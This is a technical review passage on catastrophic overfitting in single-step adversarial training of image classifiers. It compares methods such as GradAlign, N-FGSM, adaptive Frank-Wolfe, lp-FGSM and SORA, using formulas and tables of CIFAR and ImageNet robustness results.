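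An attack shortened to a step of 7/255 never reaches the outer part of an 8/255 ball, and larger values of ε would leave more of the ball unexplored. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore looked for a way to keep the full step.

### How the collapse unfolds

To find out what goes wrong, they first measured the gradient alignment between a clean image and a random point in the ball around it, averaged over many such pairs.

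At the start of training, a single gradient is a fairly good guide to the whole ball because alignment starts high. An untrained ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85. For a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and image patches.

In their FGSM run at ε = 8/255, the average PGD loss was at most 5% higher than the FGSM loss before the collapse. Around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. PGD accuracy fell to zero, while FGSM accuracy roughly doubled, to about the level such networks reach on clean images. The FGSM perturbation had become nearly harmless and no longer pointed in the same direction as PGD's.

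Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained an FGSM network and saved its weights far more often. The steep part of the collapse lasted 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Once the training attack stops working, the network is in effect training on clean images, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy.

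There may be some warning before robustness falls. In smoothed curves from three runs, Pan found that the cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. This decline is hard to reconcile with the value of 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint, and smoothing can make a sudden drop look gradual, so the length of the warning is uncertain. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another early sign, in which a few training perturbations already lower the loss instead of raising it.

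The training loss barely reveals the collapse. Pan interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this path, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, so the objective does little to push the weights back. Weak tests also miss the collapse, as measured accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%.

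De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found in *Make Some Noise* that the gradient's average l2 norm also increased by several orders of magnitude after plain and random-start FGSM training collapsed, but stayed low under PGD-10 training. A collapsed network's loss is therefore less smooth in both senses that concern the input, because its gradient is larger and varies more.

#### A network small enough to inspect

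Collapse doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters, trained with FGSM at ε = 10/255. Around epoch 6, PGD accuracy and gradient alignment fell together. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights kept growing.

The Laplace-like filter's output is mostly negative on a clean image, so most of its ReLU units are off and contribute nothing to the gradient. A little random noise turns nearly half of them on. The gradient at the noisy image therefore contains many terms that were missing at the clean image, and the cosine between the two gradients is close to zero. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters responsible for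 low alignment in deep networks.

Researchers still disagree about why training takes this route. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, with the network overfitting to the training perturbation as if it were a hidden trigger. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start mainly helps a network recover from a collapse that has begun. In its experiment, a network trained with FGSM and no random start collapsed several times, but a few batches of PGD training after each collapse restored its robustness. This is compatible with the length explanation, since a random start could both delay a collapse and help undo it.

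### Penalising misaligned gradients

If unsteady gradients cause the collapse, then keeping them steady should prevent it without shortening the step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign to the FGSM training loss:

λ · average of [1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + u))]

Here ∇L is the input gradient, u is a random point in the ball, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, so a network can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking them. The table gives average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over five runs, without early stopping.

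| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Random-start FGSM | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

This pattern is evidence that alignment helps prevent collapse. GradAlign made a large difference where training would otherwise have collapsed, including two-step PGD at 16/255, but it did not improve two-step PGD at 8/255, which did not collapse without it. At 16/255, some runs still collapsed when the penalty weight λ was small. There was no collapse even at 24/255 or 32/255, but these settings are mainly a stress test. At 32/255, the network classified only 23.07% of images correctly without an attack and 12.93% under attack, compared with 10% for guessing.

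However, GradAlign's penalty, which keeps gradients steady, did not significantly improve robustness when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on clean images instead of FGSM examples. GradAlign seems to work by keeping the single-step attack effective, so that training on it makes the network robust.

They also combined FGSM with two older penalties, one on the size of the gradient and one on its change between the clean image and the FGSM point. At 8/255 both prevented collapse, with robust accuracies of 46.69% and 47.25% respectively. At 16/255 robust accuracy with the size penalty averaged 13.64% and varied widely between runs, while the change penalty gave a stable 25.38%. GradAlign reached 28.88%, higher than both, so at this ε the direction of the gradient appears to matter more than its size.

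Stronger attacks lower the GradAlign network's accuracy but don't reveal gradient masking. On 1,000 test images, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the training and found 43.76% and 18.56% on the full test set. In a recent comparison reported by Pan, which used a longer training schedule at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.99% for GradAlign, 43.09% for random-start FGSM and 50.45% for the best single-step method.

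GradAlign's main drawback is the extra computation it needs. Its penalty contains a gradient, and training has to differentiate through that gradient, which made it about three times slower than FGSM in the original experiments. Niu and colleagues found that GradAlign took about eight times as much computation as standard training, compared with two times for FGSM and eleven for PGD-10. GradAlign therefore loses much of the saving that made single-step training attractive.

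### Longer perturbations that don't cause collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote that the random start "boils down to reducing the average magnitude of the perturbations". The main evidence against this comes from de Jorge and colleagues, who made the random start larger. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each coordinate, takes a full FGSM step of ε from the noisy image, and does not clip the result. The mean squared length is

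d·((2ε)²/3 + ε²) = (7/3)·d·ε²

so the typical training perturbation is about 1.53 times as long as a corner of the ball. If length alone caused collapse, N-FGSM should fail sooner than plain FGSM. Instead it reached 48.12% at 8/255 and 27.67% at 16/255, similar to GradAlign, at the cost of plain FGSM.

N-FGSM's step from the noisy image has length ε√d, the same as FGSM's step from the clean image. The simple explanation therefore still fails when perturbation length is measured from the point where the attack computes its gradient.

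The length of the adversarial step still matters when the noise is held fixed. With noise of up to ε, de Jorge and colleagues got 49.68% with a step of 1.25ε and zero with a step of 1.5ε. With noise of up to 0.5ε, even a step of 1.25ε led to collapse. A longer step needs more noise. Without noise, lengthening the step never helped.

These results are consistent with the error bound ½·h·‖δ‖₂², which falls if either the curvature h or the perturbation length ‖δ‖₂ falls. A shorter step reduces the length, while GradAlign and training noise may reduce the curvature. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around an image after training and found it nearly linear for N-FGSM and GradAlign but badly distorted for FGSM. That comparison is partly circular, because a network that has avoided collapse will have a more linear loss anyway.

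Niu and colleagues, who arrived at nearly the same method by simplifying GradAlign, have better evidence. They found that noise also increased gradient alignment during standard training, where there is no collapse to avoid. They also tried three other ways of altering training images, by cutting out patches or mixing images together. None of these increased alignment during FGSM training, and all three ended at 0.00% robust accuracy at 16/255, so extra variety in the images was not enough to prevent collapse.

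Results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, are less consistent. At ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start FGSM collapsed to 0.1% while plain FGSM, with its longer perturbations, kept 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues found the opposite at the same ε, with 16.49% for a random start and 0.08% without one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with different random seeds because of the computation required, so chance may account for some of the disagreement. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of perturbation length.

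### Imposed length and measured length

Long perturbations can harm single-step training even though long Frank-Wolfe attacks are typical of robust networks, because the two lengths have different origins. FGSM's length is a setting of the attack and does not depend on the loss. The Frank-Wolfe length results from running the attack, and Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tied it to steady gradient signs along the attack's path.

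If no gradient signs change between the clean image and the FGSM corner, training on the full FGSM step is reasonable. If half the signs change, a two-step Frank-Wolfe attack produces a shorter perturbation, but FGSM still goes all the way to its corner, even though the gradient there points back in half the coordinates. This makes the full step risky, because it relies on the gradient at the clean image, which is no longer accurate at the corner.

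This also explains why PGD-10 could train on corners without harm, since it imposed the maximum length only after ten gradients had chosen the direction. De Jorge and colleagues provide a further check by raising the training ε from 8/255 to 12/255 while still testing at 8/255. Random-start FGSM's robust accuracy fell from 46.08% to 0.0%. With GradAlign, FGSM's robust accuracy rose from 48.14% to 50.6%, although its clean accuracy dropped from 81.9% to 73.29%.

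## Using attack distortion to detect failing training

FGSM's perturbations are always corners of the l-infinity ball, so they have the same length whether or not the network has collapsed. A Frank-Wolfe attack produces shorter perturbations when the gradient's signs change along its path. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used the length of these perturbations first to monitor single-step training and then to decide how many attack steps to use in each epoch.

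The timing of a collapse is hard to predict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM run at ε = 8/255 collapsed around epoch 23. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a similar network trained with FGSM at the same ε collapsed around epoch 13, and training on a different single-step attack also collapsed. Testing with a strong attack after every epoch would reveal a collapse but use up much of the time that single-step training saves.

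### Monitoring an FGSM run

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM for 30 epochs and tracked the distortion ratios of FW(10) and FW(2) attacks on it. Both ratios dropped when the network collapsed.

Surprisingly, FW(2) detects the collapse even though it is a weak attack. The distortion ratio depends on how many gradient signs differ between the clean image and the FGSM corner, and many of them differ after a collapse, whether or not the attack succeeds. FW(2) fooled the collapsed network on only 16% of inputs, so the network would look very robust if judged by the attack's success rate.

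The shape of the perturbation may explain the low success rate. Suppose 30% of the signs flip and the step constant c is 2. Then 70% of the coordinates stay where FGSM put them, and the rest end up with the opposite sign and a third of the full magnitude. The cosine between this perturbation and FGSM's is 0.70. A network that has learned to handle FGSM perturbations may well handle one this similar.

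FW(2) is also a more direct check than FW(10) on the gradient that FGSM relies on, and it needs only a fifth as many gradients.

### From sign flips to a threshold

For two steps, the distortion formula reduces to a function of the share f of signs that flip:

ratio = √(1 − 4f·γ·(1 − γ)), where γ = c/(c + 1)

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts observed that more than 30% of the signs always flipped in collapsed networks, while the share could be as low as 10% in more robust ones. The matching ratios depend slightly on c.

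| Share of signs that flip | Ratio with c = 1 | Ratio with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| 15% | 0.922 | 0.931 |
| 20% | 0.894 | 0.907 |
| 30% | 0.837 | 0.856 |

To choose the threshold r for their algorithm, they used this formula to convert 15 evenly spaced flip rates between 15% and 30%.

Because 10% is the best case among robust networks, others could come much closer to 30%. Averaging over images also makes the conversion less precise. If no signs flipped on half of the images and 60% flipped on the other half, the mean ratio with c = 2 would be 0.84, compared with 0.856 if 30% flipped on every image.

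### The adaptive algorithm

The published algorithm repeats the following procedure every epoch:

1. Train on FW(2) perturbations for the first few batches and record their distortion ratios.
2. Average these ratios and compare the result with r.
3. If the average is above r, halve the number of attack steps used in the previous epoch, rounding down but never going below one.
4. Otherwise, add two steps to the previous epoch's number, up to a fixed maximum.
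5. Train on the remaining batches with the new number of steps.

The check adds little computation because the monitored batches also update the weights. If the previous epoch used five steps and the ratio is high, the next one uses two. Another high ratio reduces this to one, which is plain FGSM. Training with FGSM tends to collapse, so the algorithm relies on the next check to detect a collapse. If the ratio is low at that point, the number of steps rises to three.

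With only one check per epoch, a network could collapse completely between checks. The steep part of the collapse that Pan examined took 75 batches, and an epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches of 128 images. The extra steps would then have to repair the collapsed network. They may be able to, since a few batches of PGD training restored such networks in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*.

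An earlier version of the algorithm, from July 2021, could only reduce the number of steps. It started every epoch with a long attack and switched to a shorter one if the long attack's ratio was high. The later version runs the check on FW(2), which takes less computation, and carries the number of steps over from one epoch to the next, so training can gradually become more demanding.

#### What the guarantee covers

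Tsiligkaridis and Roberts justify cutting attack steps with their bound on weight updates. Under that bound, replacing a high-distortion K-step attack with a shorter one changes the update little if the loss gradient with respect to the weights changes slowly with the input.

The bound requires a high distortion ratio for the K-step attack, but the algorithm measures the ratio for FW(2). A high FW(2) ratio shows that the gradient signs at the clean image and at the FGSM corner mostly agree. It doesn't constrain the gradients at the later steps of a longer attack, so it supports cutting the number of steps from two to one but not from ten to five.

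The bound would be too loose for that second cut even if FW(10) had a ratio of 0.9. With c = 2, it would allow the distance between the five-step and ten-step perturbations to be more than twice the diameter of the ball. Experiments therefore have to justify the algorithm.

### Accuracy and training time

In the main experiments, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts started every network from a standard one, then trained it adversarially for 30 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and under 50-step PGD at ε = 16/255. The adaptive method's threshold was 0.900 at the smaller ε and 0.887 at the larger.

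| Training method | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Minutes | PGD-50, 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 44.12% | 15.3 | 24.76% | 15.2 |
| Adaptive Frank-Wolfe | 45.09% | 16.9 | 29.57% | 22.4 |
| PGD-5 | 45.46% | 28.3 | 30.58% | 28.2 |
| PGD-10 | 45.38% | 49.8 | 31.29% | 49.8 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 36.42% | 31.8 | 22.72% | 31.6 |

At 8/255 the adaptive method nearly matches PGD-10 in a third of the time. But PGD-2 is already within 1.3 points of PGD-10, so adaptation could add little. The adaptive method is 0.97 points more accurate than PGD-2 and takes 10% longer. Some of that lead may come from selection, because Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tried 15 thresholds and tabulated those at the ends of the best trade-off curve, but ran PGD-2 with a single step-size rule.

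Each extra PGD step added about 4.3 minutes to a run, so the adaptive method's running time was equivalent to roughly 2.4 steps per batch at 8/255 and 3.7 at 16/255.

The result at 16/255 is more impressive. Two steps are no longer enough there, and the adaptive method closes about three quarters of the gap between PGD-2 and PGD-10 in 45% of PGD-10's time. However, its clean accuracy is 58.46%, compared with 63.21% for PGD-2 and 63.17% for PGD-10. PGD-5 took six minutes longer than the adaptive method and did better on both clean and attacked images.

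The adaptive method's advantage over PGD-2 disappears on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. At 8/255, PGD-2 reached 21.99% under AutoAttack in 15.3 minutes, and the adaptive method reached 21.64% in 15.1 minutes. PGD-10 reached 23.10%, so more steps again helped little. The gap between PGD-2 and PGD-10 is much wider at 16/255, where they reached 7.14% and 11.30%, so large perturbations are a more natural use for an adaptive method.

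Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also tried two datasets of larger images, testing only with PGD-50 at 8/255. On photographs of skin lesions, the adaptive method had the best trade-off almost throughout. Its advantage was much smaller on a set of ten dog breeds. Each validation set had only about 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

The gains probably don't come from Frank-Wolfe steps being better than PGD steps. When Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained with fixed numbers of steps from one to ten, the two attacks gave comparable robustness in comparable time.

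#### Training with almost single steps

A lower threshold is a harder test of the warning signal, because the algorithm then uses single steps most of the time. With c = 2, a threshold of r = 0.865 corresponds to 28% of signs flipping, just below the level seen in collapsed networks. Using this threshold on CIFAR-10, training at 8/255 took 11.5 minutes, close to the 11.1 minutes for random-start FGSM. The adaptive method reached 41.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.97% for the random start, so a few well-timed longer attacks evidently improved robustness considerably.

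The single-step baselines were unusually weak, though. GradAlign's 36.42% is at least seven points below its results in Niu and colleagues' experiments and in Pan's comparison. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts lowered its initial learning rate to 0.01 because it did not reach high accuracy at 0.1, the rate they used for the other methods. Training for 30 epochs may have been too short at the lower rate. Random-start FGSM also did about seven points better in Pan's comparison, which used a longer schedule.

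Other results cast doubt on Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's suggestion that large perturbations are a fundamental obstacle for single-step training. At 16/255, GradAlign (in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments) and N-FGSM (in de Jorge and colleagues') both came within two percentage points of the adaptive method's 29.57%. The numbers aren't directly comparable, but they are close enough that N-FGSM, which runs as fast as plain FGSM, should have been a baseline.

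### How specific the signal is

Distortion also falls when training isn't failing. In the adaptive runs, the FW(2) ratio, averaged over five runs per threshold, tended to decline over training. It declined smoothly and gradually at high thresholds, where runs quickly moved to long attacks, and was much more variable at lower thresholds. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts interpret the decline as a sign that stronger attacks become necessary as training goes on, but they leave the reason for it open.

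The ambiguity is a serious problem for detection, though it matters little for training, where adding steps is a sensible response either way. A ratio of 0.88 might belong to a healthy network late in training or to one that has started to collapse, so a sudden fall is more informative than any fixed level. The best threshold also varied, from around 0.90 for ε = 8/255 to 0.88 for ε = 16/255. On CIFAR-100, training with r = 0.830 still gave 19.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A network at that threshold would already count as collapsed by the CIFAR-10 rule, since 0.830 corresponds to 31% of signs flipping with c = 1 and 35% with c = 2.

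#### Comparison with gradient alignment

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts compared FW(2) distortion with gradient alignment on 1,024 CIFAR-10 validation images during a training run that collapsed. Both measures distinguished the collapsed network from the healthy one. During the transition, the alignment values spread out, while the peak of the distortion values moved gradually. They thought alignment might be the slightly clearer signal.

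One possible reason is that sign flips in nearly flat coordinates lower the distortion ratio but barely affect alignment. Distortion is more practical because the two gradients it needs also produce a training example, while alignment needs a gradient at a random point that FGSM training doesn't otherwise use.

Gradient descent can also raise alignment directly, as GradAlign does by increasing the cosine between gradients. It can't do this for the distortion ratio, which depends on signs. Signs stay constant under small changes to the weights and then jump, so the ratio's derivative with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere.

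#### Correlation and cause

The monitoring run shows that distortion and robustness fall together, and other quantities fall with them. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) tracks a score for how much a network relies on features that several classes share. The score fell sharply to 2.1 after a collapse, and the paper concludes that forgetting these features is an underlying mechanism. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a correlation that would equally support unsteady gradient signs as the mechanism.

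The adaptive algorithm's success doesn't show what causes collapse, because extra attack steps help to prevent it whatever the cause. It also doesn't show that the distortion check added steps at the right moments. With the best thresholds, training began with few attack steps and increased them modestly. A fixed schedule with the same increase might do just as well. The main comparison included no such schedule among its baselines, although Tsiligkaridis and Roberts mention an earlier method that adds PGD steps as accuracy under attack improves.

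Later work intervenes on the warning sign instead of only monitoring it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* adds a penalty that discourages training perturbations from lowering the loss, and this prevented collapse with negligible extra computation. This is better evidence that such perturbations help cause collapse than a drop seen during monitoring, although the penalty could also have worked by changing something else in the network.

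## Adapting the norm or step size to the local gradient

When gradient signs are unsteady, the adaptive Frank-Wolfe algorithm adds attack steps, each of which needs another gradient. Two newer methods keep a single step and change its shape or size instead. lp-FGSM measures how unevenly magnitude is spread across the components of one gradient, while SORA compares the gradients at the two ends of the step.

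### Steps between l2 and l-infinity

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, cap the perturbation with a norm that lies between l2 and l-infinity:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is ordinary length. As p grows, the largest coordinate dominates the sum and the norm approaches the l-infinity norm.

Suppose again that the loss is linear, and that the attacker wants the largest rise g·δ with ‖δ‖_p = ε. At the best perturbation, moving one coordinate slightly more and another slightly less can't help, which requires |gᵢ| to be proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1). Solving for δᵢ and scaling the result to norm ε gives the lp step:

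δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The exponent q − 1 equals 1/(p − 1). If one slope is eight times another, its coordinate moves eight times as far with p = 2 and twice as far with p = 4. In the limit of large p, both coordinates move equally far, which gives the FGSM step.

Lowering p at a fixed ε also shortens the perturbation. For p above 2, the l2 length is greatest when every coordinate moves by the same amount, ε/d^(1/p), so the maximum is ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p). Dividing by ε√d gives a maximum distortion ratio of d^(−1/p). On CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the values are:

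| p | Greatest l2 length | As a share of ε√d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 1.05 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| ∞ | 1.74 | 1 |

### Concentrated gradients

The l2 step follows the gradient itself, and the l-infinity step follows its signs. The cosine of the angle between them is the dot product g·sign(g), which equals ‖g‖₁, divided by the two lengths:

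cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂·√d)

Three gradients with 3,072 coordinates show its range. If every slope has the same size a, then ‖g‖₁ = d·a and ‖g‖₂ = a√d, so the cosine is 1 and the two steps point the same way. If the slopes are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, their average size is σ√(2/π), and the cosine is close to √(2/π), or 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees. If a single slope accounts for nearly the whole gradient, ‖g‖₁ and ‖g‖₂ are almost equal and the cosine is 1/√3,072, or 0.018, which is an angle of 89 degrees. (The other slopes must be tiny but not exactly zero. With exact zeros, FGSM would leave those coordinates alone and the two steps would coincide.)

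Mehouachi and Jabari describe the same property with a participation ratio. Physicists use this quantity to measure how many states an electron effectively occupies. The version for gradients is

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

so the cosine is √(PR₁/d). If k slopes are equally large and the rest are negligible, PR₁ is k. For the three gradients above it is 3,072, about 1,956 and 1.

They hypothesise that catastrophic overfitting arises when a concentrated gradient, one with a low participation ratio, meets the large steps that the l-infinity norm allows. Concentration can't be enough by itself, because FGSM is the best attack on a linear loss however unequal the slopes are. But when the gradient is concentrated, less curvature is needed before the linearisation error could rival FGSM's gain. The linear gain is ε‖g‖₁, and the bound on the linearisation error is ½·h·ε²·d, where h is the largest curvature.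 Replacing the Gaussian gradient with the single-slope one, with h and ‖g‖₂ unchanged, divides the gain by 44 and leaves the error bound the same. Most of the perturbation's length then comes from coordinates that contribute almost nothing to the gain and whose slopes can easily change sign.

When Mehouachi and Jabari trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio dropped sharply as the network collapsed. On closer inspection, the ratio first rose moderately, then dropped, then partly recovered. They call these observations preliminary. The collapse could have caused the drop, as with Frank-Wolfe distortion.

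They also try to explain why noise helps by proving that adding uniform noise to a gradient raises PR₁ with high probability, provided enough of the gradient's slopes are smaller than the noise. They acknowledge that this result doesn't cover N-FGSM, which adds noise to the image. The network transforms that noise before it reaches the gradient.

### Choosing p for each image

Lowering p turns the step towards the l2 direction. lp-FGSM chooses p separately for every training image so that the angle θ shrinks by a set share β, typically between 1% and 10%. Solving for the exact p would be awkward, so Mehouachi and Jabari use a first-order approximation around q = 1:

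q = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1) / ΔH

The entropy gap ΔH is the average of log|gᵢ| weighted by |gᵢ|, minus the unweighted average, where gᵢ are the components of the gradient. It is zero when all the |gᵢ| are equal. Computing it requires only the gradient that FGSM already uses, so it adds about 2% to the training time.

For a Gaussian gradient, ΔH is log 2, or about 0.69. The last row of the table is for a much more concentrated gradient, in which the logarithms of the slopes' sizes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. This gradient has a cosine of 0.14 and a participation ratio of 56.

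| Gradient | β | p | Length as a share of ε√d | Cosine with FGSM's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.01 | 143 | 0.94 | above 0.999 |
| Gaussian | 0.04 | 37 | 0.80 | above 0.999 |
| Gaussian | 0.10 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.997 |
| Concentrated | 0.04 | 11 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

In every row, the lp step points in almost exactly the same direction as FGSM's, but its length changes. In practice, then, lp-FGSM is close to FGSM with a step size that falls as the gradient becomes more concentrated, and a shorter step was already known to delay collapse. Training with FGSM steps shortened to the same length for each image could test whether the change of norm adds anything, but Mehouachi and Jabari don't report such a run.

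The results show that a fixed p is a poor substitute for adapting p to the local gradient. On CIFAR-10, training eventually collapsed with p = 32 and above, while p = 2 and p = 4 were stable but reached only 20–40% accuracy under 50-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, training collapsed at p = 16 and above.

### How well lp-FGSM works

At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, adaptive lp-FGSM reached 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 49.51% for N-FGSM. At 16/255 its lead was much larger, 37.16% against 25.11%. Most of that lead disappeared under AutoAttack, where lp-FGSM reached 25.89% and N-FGSM 22.50%. PGD seems to overestimate lp-FGSM's robustness at this ε, possibly because of mild gradient masking. Clean accuracy also differs between the two sets of results, by about five points for lp-FGSM, so they may come from different training runs.

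Mehouachi and Jabari fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 15 epochs with β = 0.1. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| Random-start FGSM | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
| lp-FGSM | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

lp-FGSM leads by two to three points at the larger values of ε. But the other three rows are de Jorge and colleagues' published results, so training details may differ, and there are no AutoAttack results to check the lead against.

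*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison on CIFAR-10. It covers more than twenty methods, all trained with the same ResNet-18 and 100-epoch schedule and without extra data. Mehouachi and Jabari added lp-FGSM under the same protocol. Used alone, lp-FGSM reached 46.77% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, nine points above plain FGSM with nearly the same amount of computation, but one point below N-FGSM's 47.77%.

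lp-FGSM needed two additions to reach 49.62%. One was a noisy start, with uniform noise of up to ε on each coordinate. The other was a consistency term, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on the noisy and attacked images. Training then took 1.42 times as long as with FGSM. These additions account for most of the final accuracy, although the paper's title describes its solution as noiseless. With the same additions, plain FGSM reached 49.34% on two of three random seeds. On the third, it collapsed at epoch 37, and its best checkpoint scored 39.21%.

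The lp step therefore mainly makes training with this recipe more stable, and it also adds about three points of clean accuracy. Three seeds are few for judging stability, however, and the lp step doesn't guarantee it. On CIFAR-100, lp-FGSM without the additions collapsed late in training at β = 0.04. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β there.

### Does collapse belong to the l-infinity norm?

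The work on lp-FGSM started from the observation that single-step training collapses under an l-infinity cap but not under an l2 cap. Mehouachi and Jabari trained one network with an l-infinity cap of 8/255 and another with an l2 cap of 32/255, then tested each against 50-step PGD with its own cap. Accuracy collapsed in the l-infinity run and stayed stable in the l2 run.

The l2 cap allows much shorter perturbations than the l-infinity cap. An l2 radius of 32/255 is 0.125, while a corner of the 8/255 cube has length 1.74, so the l2 network trained on perturbations only 7% as long. An FGSM step that short would need an ε of about 0.6/255, and FGSM doesn't collapse at such small values either. In the same paper's AutoAttack results, it kept 74.72% accuracy at 2/255 and 61.58% at 4/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could train with plain FGSM up to 6/255, where the perturbation has length 1.30,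 about ten times the l2 radius used here.

The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the perturbation's length. Teymourian and colleagues trained with a larger l2 radius of 0.5 and reached 53.72% accuracy under PGD-10, but that radius is still only 29% of the l-infinity length, and they also used an adaptive step size. The runs with fixed p have the same problem, because lowering p also lowers the greatest possible length.

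A fairer test would raise ε as p falls, by a factor of d^(1/p), to keep the maximum perturbation length constant. If networks still collapsed only at high p, the norm itself would matter. The control would still be imperfect, because an l2 ball of radius 1.74 contains the whole 8/255 cube and also allows far larger changes to single pixels, which makes training against it harder.

### Overfitting to one step size

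SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, starts from a different observation, that a collapsed network's accuracy can rise as the attack's ε grows, whereas a robust network's falls steadily. They trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 until it collapsed, then tested it with FGSM at other values of ε. Its accuracy rose from 38.17% at 3/255 to 91.33% at 5/255, then fell to 58.07% at 9/255.

They call this epsilon overfitting. Along the FGSM direction, the loss rises to a bump near the clean image, then falls to a low, flat region where the training attack usually lands. An attack that stops on the bump succeeds easily, and the network's accuracy under PGD at 3/255 was 0.19%. Training with a larger ε moved the peak in accuracy to a larger ε, which supports the idea that the network had fitted the step size used in training. Teymourian and colleagues found similar patterns on several datasets.

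If a network can fit one step size, two remedies are to vary the step at random and to stop it at the bump. SORA does both, and a measure called PertAlign motivates stopping at the bump.

#### PertAlign and the Hessian

PertAlign is the cosine between the input gradient at the attack's starting point and the input gradient at the finished perturbation. Training already computes the starting gradient to build the attack. The second gradient takes little extra computation, because backpropagation for the weight update only has to continue through one more layer to reach the input. The two-step Frank-Wolfe ratio compares almost the same pair of gradients, but uses only their signs.

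A step of size α in direction v changes the gradient by about αHv, where H is the input Hessian. Only the part of Hv perpendicular to g turns the gradient. For small steps, the angle of the turn is α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖, and since 1 − cos φ is close to φ²/2 for a small angle φ,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2)·‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

PertAlign therefore falls when curvature turns the gradient, and it falls further if the gradient is small. It isn't affected by curvature that only changes the gradient's length. For example, if the loss is t + 500t² in each coordinate, with t measured from the clean image, every slope is 32 times larger at the FGSM corner, but PertAlign is still exactly 1. The approximation also assumes a small step, and a full FGSM step is too large for it when the network has collapsed.

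In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign started to fall around batch 3,775, and accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. That gap of about an eighth of an epoch is enough time to react if PertAlign is checked every batch. GradAlign's cosine gave a warning just as early, so PertAlign's advantage is that it needs no extra gradient.

#### Choosing the step from the change in slope

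To choose the step size, SORA uses a related quantity that does register changes in length. Let p now stand for the signed gradient at the start, and g′ for the gradient at the end of a step of size α. The slope of the loss along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end. Call their ratio r = p·g′/‖g‖₁. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate, so it reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at

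α* = α / (1 − r)

If the slope has halved by the end of the step, r is 1/2 and the peak is two step lengths from the start. If the loss is falling at the end of the step as steeply as it was rising at the start, r is −1 and the peak was halfway along the step. If r is 1 or more, the loss has no peak ahead and the attack takes the largest step allowed.

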